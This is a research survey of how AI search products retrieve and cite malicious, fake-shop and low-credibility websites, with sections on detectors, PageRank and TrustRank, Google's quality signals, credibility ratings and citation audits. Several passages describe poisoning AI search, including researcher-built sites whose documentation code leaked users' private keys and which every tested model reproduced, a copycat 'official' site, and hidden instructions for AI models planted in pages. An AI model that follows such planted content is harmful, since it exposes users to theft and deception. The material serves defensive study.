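ChatGPT Search's protection against malicious sites came largely from what happened after the search. It retrieved about three malicious addresses per keyword query, more than most of the other products, but cited only 13.2% of them in its answers. Perplexity Pro cited 70.7% of the malicious addresses it retrieved, and Doubao cited 67.6%, though most of Doubao's citations came with a warning.

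Natural questions were safer on most products. They raised the number of ChatGPT responses with no malicious address from 39 to 60 out of 100. Kimi and Doubao did worse with natural questions, and the researchers noticed that both refused some bare words, such as "gambling", but answered when the same word was part of a polite question. Submitting an address was riskier. Of 49 malicious addresses that Grok had previously shown only as sources and could still open, 48 appeared in the answer itself when submitted.

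These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The keywords came from malicious sites, so each query closely matched at least one bad page. The products have also changed since the paper appeared in August 2025. Its case studies used models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced.

Luo and colleagues also compared the seven products with Google and Bing, using 40 new queries based on data from January to May 2025. The search engines ran in safe-search mode, which probably wouldn't stop phishing. All seven AI products returned malicious sites for fewer queries than either search engine did. But the researchers had already reported the malicious sites they knew of to the AI companies, which had started to fix the problem, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of search is safer.

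A blocklist wouldn't have caught the sites used in two case studies, because both were new and nobody had reported them. The researchers built the sites and tested them on Perplexity with eight models. One site belonged to an invented cryptocurrency platform, and its documentation contained code that would send a user's private access key to the platform. All eight models reproduced the code and told users to insert their own key. In the other study, a copycat site appeared three weeks after the original and claimed to be the official one. All eight models treated the copycat as official and warned users about the original.

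### Detecting unlisted sites

Luo and colleagues also built a defence that doesn't depend on a site being listed. An AI agent reads the finished answer, runs a detector on each linked address, and adds warnings or safer alternatives. They tried it with three detectors:

- XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, uses 15 features of an address and its page, such as the age of the domain.
- PhishLLM looks for pages that imitate a brand and ask for login details.
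- HtmlLLM, which the researchers designed, gives GPT-4.1 the address and the page's code.

The researchers tested the detectors on 83 malicious and 121 harmless addresses, and they tested the complete defence on 46 answers that had cited a malicious site without warning the user. The fourth column below applies each detector's false positive rate to 20 harmless search results.

| Detector | Malicious addresses caught | Harmless addresses flagged | Flags expected among 20 harmless results | Risky answers corrected |
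|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishLLM | 2 of 83 | 7 of 121 (5.8%) | 1.2 | 12 of 46 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 of 83 | 13 of 121 (10.7%) | 2.1 | 36 of 46 |
| XGBoost | 83 of 83 | 83 of 121 (68.6%) | 13.7 | 46 of 46 |

Instructions without a detector corrected 17 of the 46 answers. PhishLLM did even worse, partly because about half of the malicious addresses weren't phishing sites. XGBoost caught everything, but it would also flag about 14 of every 20 harmless results.

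HtmlLLM was the best compromise. The researchers describe its 10.7% false positive rate as minor. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about two of 20 harmless results on average, and there is only about a 10% chance that it would flag none.

Malicious pages made up 41% of the test addresses, a far higher share than in most searches. If 1,000 search results included ten malicious pages, HtmlLLM would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 106 harmless ones, or about 13 for every malicious page caught. The agent can undo some of these mistakes because the underlying model recognises many official sites from its training. That probably helps well-known sites more than the little-known specialist's site (Page D). The agent's instructions also cover spam and fake news, so it may flag pages that don't belong on a blocklist of malicious sites.

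### Fake shops in shopping answers

A newer test used questions that ordinary shoppers might ask. Podqi, which sells brands protection against counterfeits and impostor sites, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about roughly 151 brands, from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions included where to buy a brand, whether it ships internationally, and what its regional websites are. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one, or sold knockoffs.

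*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site across the three, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers, so about 6% of all its answers showed a risky site without a warning.

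Podqi started with real brands, whereas Luo and colleagues started with malicious sites, so Podqi's rates are probably closer to what a shopper would experience. They still don't represent shopping in general, because questions about regional websites produced more risky results than others, and many shoppers never ask them. Podqi also has a commercial interest, since brands worried about fake shops may become its customers. Its definition of risk is broad and includes sellers of knockoffs, who may still deliver a product. The ranking of the three assistants is more informative than the exact percentages, because Podqi tested all three with the same questions and the same definition.

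In June 2026, TechSpot reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to clones of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Such clones accept orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details.

Page B would probably get past a blocklist too. It is only a week old, and in the PhishLumos data, people confirmed a campaign a median of eight days after the system identified it. A fake shop can also go unreported for longer than a phishing site, because its victims expect to wait for a parcel and may not complain for weeks. Until then, a malware scanner would find nothing wrong with the page.

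A detector has a better chance of catching a fake shop if it can compare the shop's web address with the brand's real one. A model can probably supply Lululemon's address but may not be able to supply a small brand's. This could help explain why scam sites displaced smaller brands most often in Podqi's test. The domain's age is another clue, but legitimate new shops also have new domains.

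## Domain authority: scoring how well regarded a site is

A week-old fake shop (Page B) may not be on any blocklist yet, but hardly any other site links to it. If a search engine ranks sites partly by a score for how well regarded they are, the shop will probably appear far down the results even before anyone reports it. Search marketers call this kind of score domain authority. It is based mainly on links and partly on other evidence about the whole site.

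The score measures a site's reputation, but people who ask an assistant a question usually want accuracy. Using authority in search therefore relies on reputable sites also tending to be accurate.

### PageRank and TrustRank

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described PageRank in 1998. It treats each link as a vote, and a vote from a highly ranked page counts for more. A common form of the equation is

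PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages, and the sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page divides its PageRank equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85, which corresponds to a person who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there in the long run.

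In 2004, researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed a variant called TrustRank to deal with spam. People first check some pages by hand and choose good ones as seeds. The random jumps then go only to the seeds:

TR(p) = (1 − d) × s(p) + d × Σ TR(q)/L(q)

If there are k seeds, s(p) is 1/k for a seed and zero for every other page.

Take a web of six pages. S is a respected page that links to A and B. A links back to S, B links to C, and C links to S. X and Y link only to each other. With d = 0.85, the scores are as follows:

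| Page | PageRank | TrustRank, seeded on S | TrustRank if A also links to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.258 | 0.452 | 0.293 |
| A | 0.135 | 0.192 | 0.124 |
| B | 0.135 | 0.192 | 0.124 |
| C | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.106 |
| X | 0.167 | 0 | 0.191 |
| Y | 0.167 | 0 | 0.162 |

PageRank scores X and Y above A, B and C, although X and Y have no incoming links except from each other. X and Y each start with 0.15/6 = 0.025 and receive 85% of the other's score. Their scores are equal, so X = 0.025 + 0.85X, which gives 0.167. A spammer can build the same loop with two cheap websites.

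TrustRank gives X and Y a score of zero because no chain of links leads to them from S. It scores C lower than A and B because C is two links away from the seed, while A and B are one link away.

The last column shows the scores if A's owner sells a link to X, or a hacker adds one. X now scores higher than A, because X and Y keep passing the trust they receive back and forth. One link has much less effect in a web of billions of pages, but it still passes trust regardless of why it was added.

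The little-known specialist (Page D) has the opposite problem. If D joined this web and no page linked to it, its PageRank would be 0.15/7, or about 0.021, and its TrustRank would be zero, the same as a spam ring's.

Companies that sell search-marketing tools publish scores, such as Moz's Domain Authority and Ahrefs' Domain Rating, that estimate a site's standing from links their own crawlers have found. Google doesn't use these scores, so a site with a high score may still rank poorly on Google or in an AI assistant's search backend.

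### Google's quality score

In 2024, a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government then asked the court to make Google share some of its data with competitors, and the dispute over that request made details of Google's ranking system public.

In the US Department of Justice exhibit *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim described a score called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which measures a page's quality, meaning its trustworthiness. The score is largely static and depends mostly on the site rather than the user's query, but for a narrow technical question, for example, Google may prefer a more technical site to a good general one.

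Kim started Google's page quality team around 2008, when content farms had become a serious problem. These companies paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak explained in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) that Google had judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers built large sites full of useless pages to attract searchers and show them ads, so Google's engineers had to develop new signals.

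Scoring a whole site makes sense against content farms, because each article may look passable alone and the problem is easier to see across thousands of them. It also means that a new article on a respected site, good or bad, benefits from the site's reputation before anyone has read the article.

PageRank is one input to the quality score. Kim described it as measuring distance from a known good source. That sounds closer to TrustRank than to the original PageRank equation, which had no known good sources. Google also uses links, along with the words on the page and users' clicks, to help judge whether a page is relevant to a query.

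How much weight links carry is less clear. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) calls PageRank "a key quality signal", so links evidently still matter to Google. The same page includes the words "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself", which the opinion attributes to a question that the government's side put to James Allan, Google's expert witness. PPC Land reported them as Allan's testimony. Neither quotation gives the share of the score that comes from links.

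Google's lawyers and Allan were also on the two calls, which took place when Google was about to argue that sharing data would let competitors copy its work. That is a reason to be cautious about the engineers' claims that competitors could easily reverse-engineer the signals, but less of a reason to doubt their description of what Q* measures.

### How Google selects pages for Gemini

FastSearch, the faster ranking with which Google grounds its Gemini models, relies on signals from a model called RankEmbed, according to the court.

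RankEmbed turns the query and each page into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning among other things. It compares the two vectors with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the question is (0.6, 0.8). A page at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and a page at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The first page ranks higher, even if it shares few exact words with the question.

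This comparison is very fast, and FastSearch also saves time by retrieving fewer documents. The court found that FastSearch's results are lower quality than those from Google's full search. The speed helps a model that may search several times before it answers, but its answer is then based on weaker results.

This passage doesn't mention AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, or an absence of links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* nevertheless concluded from it that AI Overviews don't use links in ranking. The idea came from Ryan Jones, a search marketer, who also suspected that FastSearch skips some spam and quality checks. He may be partly right, and skipped checks would help explain the spammy sites he had seen in early AI Overviews.

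Links could still affect what Gemini reads in several ways. Nayak said that RankEmbed's vectors reflect semantic properties "in addition to other signals", which he didn't list in the published notes. RankEmbed also learns from search logs and human raters' scores. People mostly click on results near the top, and links helped put those results there, so RankEmbed may indirectly learn some of Google's older preferences. Google also tries to keep spam out of its index before ranking, which benefits FastSearch too if it draws on the same index.

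None of this shows that links have much influence on grounding. FastSearch probably relies more on similarity of meaning, and less on authority, than full search does. Its lower quality is consistent with that, but could also result from retrieving fewer documents.

The evidence on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries is mixed. Nayak said it can do poorly on them, but according to a part of the opinion quoted by Search Engine Journal, it improved Google's answers to them. Both could be true if RankEmbed is useful alongside the full set of signals but unreliable when ranking depends mostly on it. In that case, the switch to FastSearch would do the most harm to answers that need a specialist's page.

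Much less is publicly known about how other companies' backends use authority. A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor answers. OpenAI began building its own index after quality problems with outside search providers.

### Which sites AI search cites

If authority mattered less in AI search, AI search products should cite different sites from those at the top of an ordinary results page. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through Google, Bing and six AI search products for *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the US in summer 2025 and from related questions that Google suggested.

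The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while Google and Bing showed 10.3 on the first page of results. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% appeared only in AI search and 38% appeared in both AI and traditional search. These percentages count each domain once, however often it was cited, so AI-only domains may account for a much smaller share of citations.

The researchers measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of websites in which 1 is the most popular. They took credibility scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose human raters mainly cover news sites, and rescaled them to run from −10 to 10. They counted a domain as malicious if at least two security vendors had flagged it.

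| Search product | Median popularity rank | Mean credibility | Malicious domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 2.48 | 0.32% |
| Google | 746 | 2.54 | 0.23% |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 2.95 | 0.23% |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 3.23 | 0.25% |
| Bing | 2,412 | 4.38 | 0.42% |
| Grok | 2,507 | 3.17 | 0.34% |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 2.16 | 0.26% |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 2.79 | 0.34% |

Every AI product except ChatGPT cited less popular domains than Google did. The comparison with Bing is mixed, since the median domain cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Mode was more popular than Bing's. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that AI search tends to use less popular domains.

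AI search was no more credible or safe overall than conventional search. The AI products' credibility scores fell between Google's and Bing's, except for ChatGPT and Gemini, which scored below both. Bing scored highest partly because its own domain, bing.com, has a high rating and made up 28% of its rated results. No AI product had a lower share of malicious domains than Google, though all had a lower share than Bing.

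Popularity and credibility weren't closely related across the eight products. ChatGPT and Google had the most popular domains but two of the three lowest credibility scores. Eight products are too few to establish a pattern, though, and web traffic isn't the same as authority.

Conventional ranking still seems somewhat related to what AI search cites. When a cited domain also appeared in Bing's results for the same query, it ranked first 23% of the time, compared with 15% on Google. An even spread over ten places would give about 10%. But the top results also tend to be the most relevant, so AI products could arrive at the same sites without using authority.

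Zhang and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish domains found only in AI search from those found only on Google or Bing. The two most useful features were a domain's popularity and its number of outgoing links. The AI-only domains were less popular and had more outgoing links. This correlation doesn't prove that AI products favour sites with many outgoing links, but if they do, spammers could exploit this easily. A site's owner can add outgoing links at will, whereas incoming links have to come from someone else.

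### A preference for independent media

In *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025), a group at the University of Toronto looked at types of sources instead of popularity. They reported an "overwhelming" bias in AI search towards what marketers call earned media, which is coverage by independent publications and reviewers rather than a brand's own site or social media. They advised brands to get more of that coverage.

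Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, from the same group, give figures for 300 queries about consumer electronics:

| Search product | Independent media | Social media and forums |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 41% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | not given |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 1% |

The word "overwhelming" fits Claude much better than Gemini, which was only five percentage points above Google. The preference also depended on the question. Independent media made up between 59% and 86% of the AI systems' sources when someone wanted to compare products, but the brands' own sites made up more than half when someone wanted to buy. GPT-4o classified the sources, including its own, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

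The findings that AI search prefers independent media and that it cites less popular sites are compatible, because independent media includes a headphone-testing site with a few thousand readers as well as *Forbes*. Reddit and YouTube are among the most visited sites in the world. If an AI product replaces them with several small review sites, the share of independent media goes up and the average popularity goes down. The findings also come from studies that used different questions, one on trending topics and the other on electronics.

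The Toronto results are weak evidence that AI search favors authoritative sites, because a publication can be independent without being authoritative. A brand can pay for coverage on a small review site, and the site would still count as independent under the researchers' three categories.

The group also measured how many domains the AI systems shared with Google's top ten, using 1,000 requests such as "Rank the best laptops from 1 to 10". They divided the number of shared domains by the number of distinct domains in the two lists combined. The average overlap was 4% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini, 13% for Claude and 15% for Perplexity.

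These figures are low partly because assistants cite fewer domains than Google lists. If an assistant cited three domains and all of them were among Google's ten, the overlap would still be only 30%. But a short list alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o shared no domain with Google on more than half of the requests.

### Rented sections of respected sites

When a search engine scores a whole site, the owner of a well-regarded site can charge others to host pages that benefit from its score. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of a reputable medical website that hosts a low-quality page promoting online casinos. The casino page would probably rank far lower on a domain of its own.

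Google calls this practice site reputation abuse. It introduced a policy against it in March 2024 and widened the policy that November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). A human reviewer can take a "manual action", which demotes only the offending section of a site. Moving the content to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't fix the problem, according to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024).

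News publishers objected that the policy penalised legitimate business. Many of them earn money from sponsored sections or from product reviews that bring a commission on each sale, and a manual action could remove these sections from search almost overnight. Both sides have a point, because a rented casino page and a newspaper's carefully edited product reviews can look alike from outside. Both may come from another company, and both rank better because of the site that hosts them.

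EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google 'demoting' some publishers in search results* (2025) reported that the European Commission had opened an investigation in November 2025 into whether Google gave publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. The investigation falls under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported in May that Google had offered to change its spam policy.

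Google announced the change on 28 August. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that manual actions under the policy stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) two days later. For those searches, Google may instead separate the section from its host site so that it ranks on its own over time. Owners who think an action was a mistake can still ask Google to reconsider, and eligible sites can then go to mediation.

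Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, distinguishes demotion, which pushes a section below the place it would otherwise have, from separation, which only removes the help it was getting from its host. A casino page with no merit of its own may rank equally low either way. A newspaper's good reviews should rank higher under separation, because they can earn their own reputation. The weakness of separation is that Google hasn't committed to doing it in every case, or to how quickly it will do it.

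Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed "the repeal of this policy", according to Citizen Digital's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. The policy still applies in full outside Europe, and Google can still separate sections in Europe, so "repeal" overstates the change. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have formally closed the case.

These measures apply to Google's own search results, and Google hasn't explained whether manual actions or separation also affect FastSearch. Google's penalties don't protect an assistant that uses Brave's or Amazon's index, so Brave or Amazon would have to find the same casino page independently.

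### From a respected site to an accurate page

The argument for relying on authority is that a model that reads mainly well-regarded sites will get mostly accurate information and lose little by ignoring the others. This assumes that knowledgeable people link to good sites, that the people who earned those links still run the sites and control what appears on them, and that well-regarded sites are usually accurate.

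Links express approval often enough to be a useful signal, and treating them that way made Google's early results much better than its competitors'. But basic PageRank counts a link to a scam the same way whether the linking page recommends it or warns readers about it. It also counts bought or planted links. TrustRank resists isolated spam rings, but a single link from a trusted page can pass trust to a ring, as the six-page example showed.

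A site's links may also have been earned by a previous owner. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it, and the old links still point there. Neither equation contains a term for who owns a site, so a charity's former address could give a new owner's advertising some of the charity's standing until the search engine detects the change. On a hacked site, the owner is the same but a stranger has added pages or links. A search engine can look for sudden changes in a site's subject or style, though a careful attacker would try to avoid them.

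Even an honest and attentive owner may not control every page on a site. Publishers rent out sections, and open platforms let almost anyone write. Reddit's reputation comes from years of contributions by millions of people, and the promotional comment in the Reddit thread (Page C) benefits from it. The hidden instructions for AI models in the good article (Page F) benefit from their site's reputation in the same way. A score for the whole site can't distinguish the comment or the instructions from the honest text around them.

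The step from reputation to accuracy is the hardest to check. Google's engineers have tested site quality for many years and evidently still consider it worth measuring, which is some evidence that it helps on average. But Nayak recalled reports that a Holocaust denier's page had come first for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Google had to change its system to put reliable results first. A page can match a question closely and attract many links from people who share its author's beliefs. The polished site with false stories (Page E) could gain authority in the same way.

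A filter based on authority also removes good pages, such as Page D. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that when sources are less common, "we may not know that they even exist". Witnesses in the Google case called this the 80–20 problem, because a new index can soon answer about 80% of queries, but the remaining 20% often depend on very specific, obscure sources. For those queries, the only page with the answer may be the one with the fewest links.

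Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds 500 pages on well-regarded sites, of which 95% are accurate, and 500 on obscure sites, of which 80% are accurate. Dropping the obscure sites would raise the accuracy of the remaining pages from 87.5% to 95%, but it would also discard 400 accurate pages along with 100 inaccurate ones. That could be a good trade for a common medical question, which many reputable sites answer, but it would be a bad one for a question about a rare insect.

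A search backend can reduce the loss by using authority to rank results without excluding any. The difference may be small in practice, because a specialist's page ranked far down the list for low authority will seldom appear in the answer.

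## Source credibility: ratings by people and by models

Source credibility is a judgment of how a publisher works, including whether it checks its claims, corrects its errors and tells readers who owns it. Link-based scores don't measure this. The polished site with false stories (Page E) can be popular and well linked, even though a person who checked its stories against the evidence would call it unreliable.

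Raters usually judge whole sites because nobody can check every page, so a rating indicates only how likely a particular page is to be accurate. A credible publisher can get a story wrong, and some pages on an unreliable site may be accurate, such as a copied weather forecast.

### How people rate news sites

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site gets either all or none of the points for each of nine criteria:

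| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or seriously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
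| Names the people in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

Page E would lose 22 points for its false stories. It would probably also lose the 18 points for the second criterion, because NewsGuard lists failing the first as a reason to fail the second. Leaving the stories uncorrected would probably lose it another 12.5. If it passed everything else, it would score 47.5, which NewsGuard labels "Proceed with Caution".

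Sites with similar totals can have different faults. A site that failed only the first two criteria would score 60. An accurate but secretive site could score 62.5 if it published no corrections, didn't label its advertising, and didn't name its owners, editors or writers. Both would have been green under NewsGuard's old system, which marked sites green from 60 points and red below that (NewsGuard, *Note to Users*). NewsGuard now shows the exact score, but an AI company that wanted accurate sources would learn more from the nine separate results.

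Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings Zhang and colleagues used to compare search products, gives each site four marks from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* combines them as follows:

0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

In its own example, a site with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets 5.45, or "Mixed". For a separate credibility rating, a site can earn up to four points for factual reporting, three for a lack of political bias, two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. Sites in countries that restrict the press lose points. Six points or more means high credibility, and three to five means medium.

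Popularity therefore counts towards credibility here. If Page E were ten years old and had high traffic, it would get three points, enough for a medium rating, even with none for accuracy or balance. Media Bias/Fact Check prevents this by automatically giving a low rating to any source it classifies as questionable, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific. However, the site has to be classified first, and Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on outside fact-checkers, who may not have looked at a new site yet.

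The raters mostly agree. Broniatowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that scores from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lin and colleagues (2023) found that six sets of ratings generally correlated highly. They merged the sets into one score for each of 11,520 websites using principal component analysis, which here finds the single scale that best captures what the ratings have in common.

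This agreement makes it unlikely that a rating is one company's arbitrary judgment. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because the raters rely partly on the same fact checks and reward the same professional habits, so they could make the same mistakes.

### How models rate the same sites

A language model could rate far more sites than a team of journalists. In 2023, Yang and Menczer asked ChatGPT to rate news outlets and found that its ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts. When they extended the test to nine models, the models agreed with each other more than with the experts and favoured left-leaning sources in their ratings.

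*LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could tell a site's political leaning from its web address alone. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, with a slight skew to the left. But GPT-4 gave no classification for about two-thirds of the sites, especially the less popular ones, so the correlation covers only the remaining third. Political leaning is also probably easier to infer from a site's name than reliability is.

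In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared credibility ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and examined which words the models associated with credibility. In the version they later published, which covered six models, they concluded that models tend to confuse the form of a text with its reliability. That would be a serious weakness when judging Page E, which reads like a professional news site.

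Models may agree with human raters partly because the ratings were in their training data. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its reports openly, and many other pages discuss which outlets are trustworthy. A model that repeats what its training data said about a famous newspaper might have no information about a site that appeared last month. These studies tested much older models than today's assistants use. Newer models probably recognise more sites, and they can search for information about a publisher before judging it, which Loru and colleagues also tried.

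### Audits of the sources that AI search cites

The most detailed audit, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), covers both the quality of the sources and how well they support the answer. The researchers tested four assistants with web search switched on, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries. They put each claim to each assistant in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it, for a total of 600 conversations per assistant.

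The researchers rated the cited domains mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check and left unrated domains out of the percentages. To measure groundedness, they split each answer into small factual statements and had the model Llama 3.3 70B judge whether passages from the cited pages supported each one.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
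| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Low-credibility sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations that cited disinformation | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements supported by a cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements supported by a credible source | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

Most of the sources that weren't credible had mixed ratings, and few were clearly bad. But even a small share of bad sources affects more conversations when an assistant cites more pages. GPT-5's share of low-credibility sources was about three times Perplexity's, and it also cited more than three times as many sources, so over four times as many of its conversations included disinformation. Citing fewer pages is a crude filter that seems to work, but it also narrows the range of views and evidence.

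An answer can be well grounded and still wrong, because a statement copied accurately from Page E counts as supported. Qwen Chat seldom cited low-credibility sources, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on them.

GPT-5 switched automatically to its slower "thinking" mode in 58 of the 600 conversations. Low-credibility sources made up 0.4% of its citations in those conversations and 2.2% in the rest. Thinking may have helped, but the questions that triggered it may also have had better sources available. The user's attitude seemed to matter less. GPT-4o's low-credibility share was 1.8% for users who wanted to check a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it, but the margins of error overlap.

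The test was probably easier than many real questions because every claim already had a published fact check. About 89% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. A new rumour would not have a fact check yet. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, collected between March and May 2025. The models were answering questions from users of AI Search Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. News outlets made up 9% of the citations, ranging from 7.7% for Perplexity to 19.1% for OpenAI. A few outlets received most of the news citations, and low-credibility outlets were rarely cited.

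Yang had quality ratings for the outlets behind 80.8% of the news citations, but those made up only about 7% of all citations. The rest went to unrated news sites and to companies, forums, reference works and other pages that news raters mostly don't cover. Even if low-credibility news is rare in AI search, unreliable product reviews or health advice may be common, and this method wouldn't detect them.

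Yang also found a "pronounced liberal bias" in the news citations. The measure compares how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared each outlet on Twitter, so it reflects the outlet's audience rather than the slant of its articles. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources was significantly associated with which answer users preferred. Tuning an assistant to please users would therefore put little pressure on a company to cite better news.

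Other audits assess the answers themselves. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics in 35% of tests, up from 18% a year earlier. One reason for the rise is that the chatbots gave no answer in 31% of the 2024 tests but answered every question in 2025, by which time more of them could search the web. Among only the questions they answered, the rate of false claims rose less, from about 26% to 35%.

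Chatbots compared better with search engines a year later, when NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test carried out with NewsGuard, found that they failed less often. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search results did, so the advantage probably came from how the models used their sources. However, the test defined failure differently for the two. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false narrative or accepted a false premise, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

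Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reported a much worse result, with material flaws in 90% of chatbot answers about the US midterm elections. These flaws included factual errors, partisan lean and poor choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the flawed answers must have failed only on bias or sources, where experts are more likely to disagree.

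### Why unreliable pages reach the answer

On some questions, hardly any reliable pages exist. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for this situation. A search engine can rank only the pages it has, so anyone who publishes on a neglected subject may rank first because there is little competition.

Local politics has many such gaps. Less than two weeks before the November 2026 midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presented itself as local news, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten sites, in a larger group of 37, that each promoted a Democrat in a competitive House race.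 NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

The Beacon was unreliable because it hid its purpose. Its stories may have been accurate, so a fact check of each sentence might have found nothing wrong. NewsGuard's criteria on ownership and undisclosed one-sidedness are better suited to detecting this kind of site, but a rater would have had to examine it before the election. According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a search company can keep them out of its answers. Link-based ranking may have helped, since a new site with 16 stories is unlikely to have many links.

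Publishers can make a void larger by refusing AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared robots.txt files and found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023, while the share among misinformation sites had hardly changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search could find ten reputable pages and two unreliable ones. If 60% of the reputable pages and 9% of the unreliable ones were unavailable, the share of unreliable pages would rise from 17% to about 31%. The real effect on search is probably smaller, because many publishers block only the crawlers that collect training data. The low rates of unreliable news in the audits also suggest that enough good sources remain for most questions.

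The best-known attempt to exploit these gaps is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in 33% of tests. It argued that the network had "infected" Western AI tools by publishing articles in bulk, including 3.6 million in 2024.

Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to point out that the claim was false. The references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers attributed them to data voids rather than deliberate manipulation of the models.

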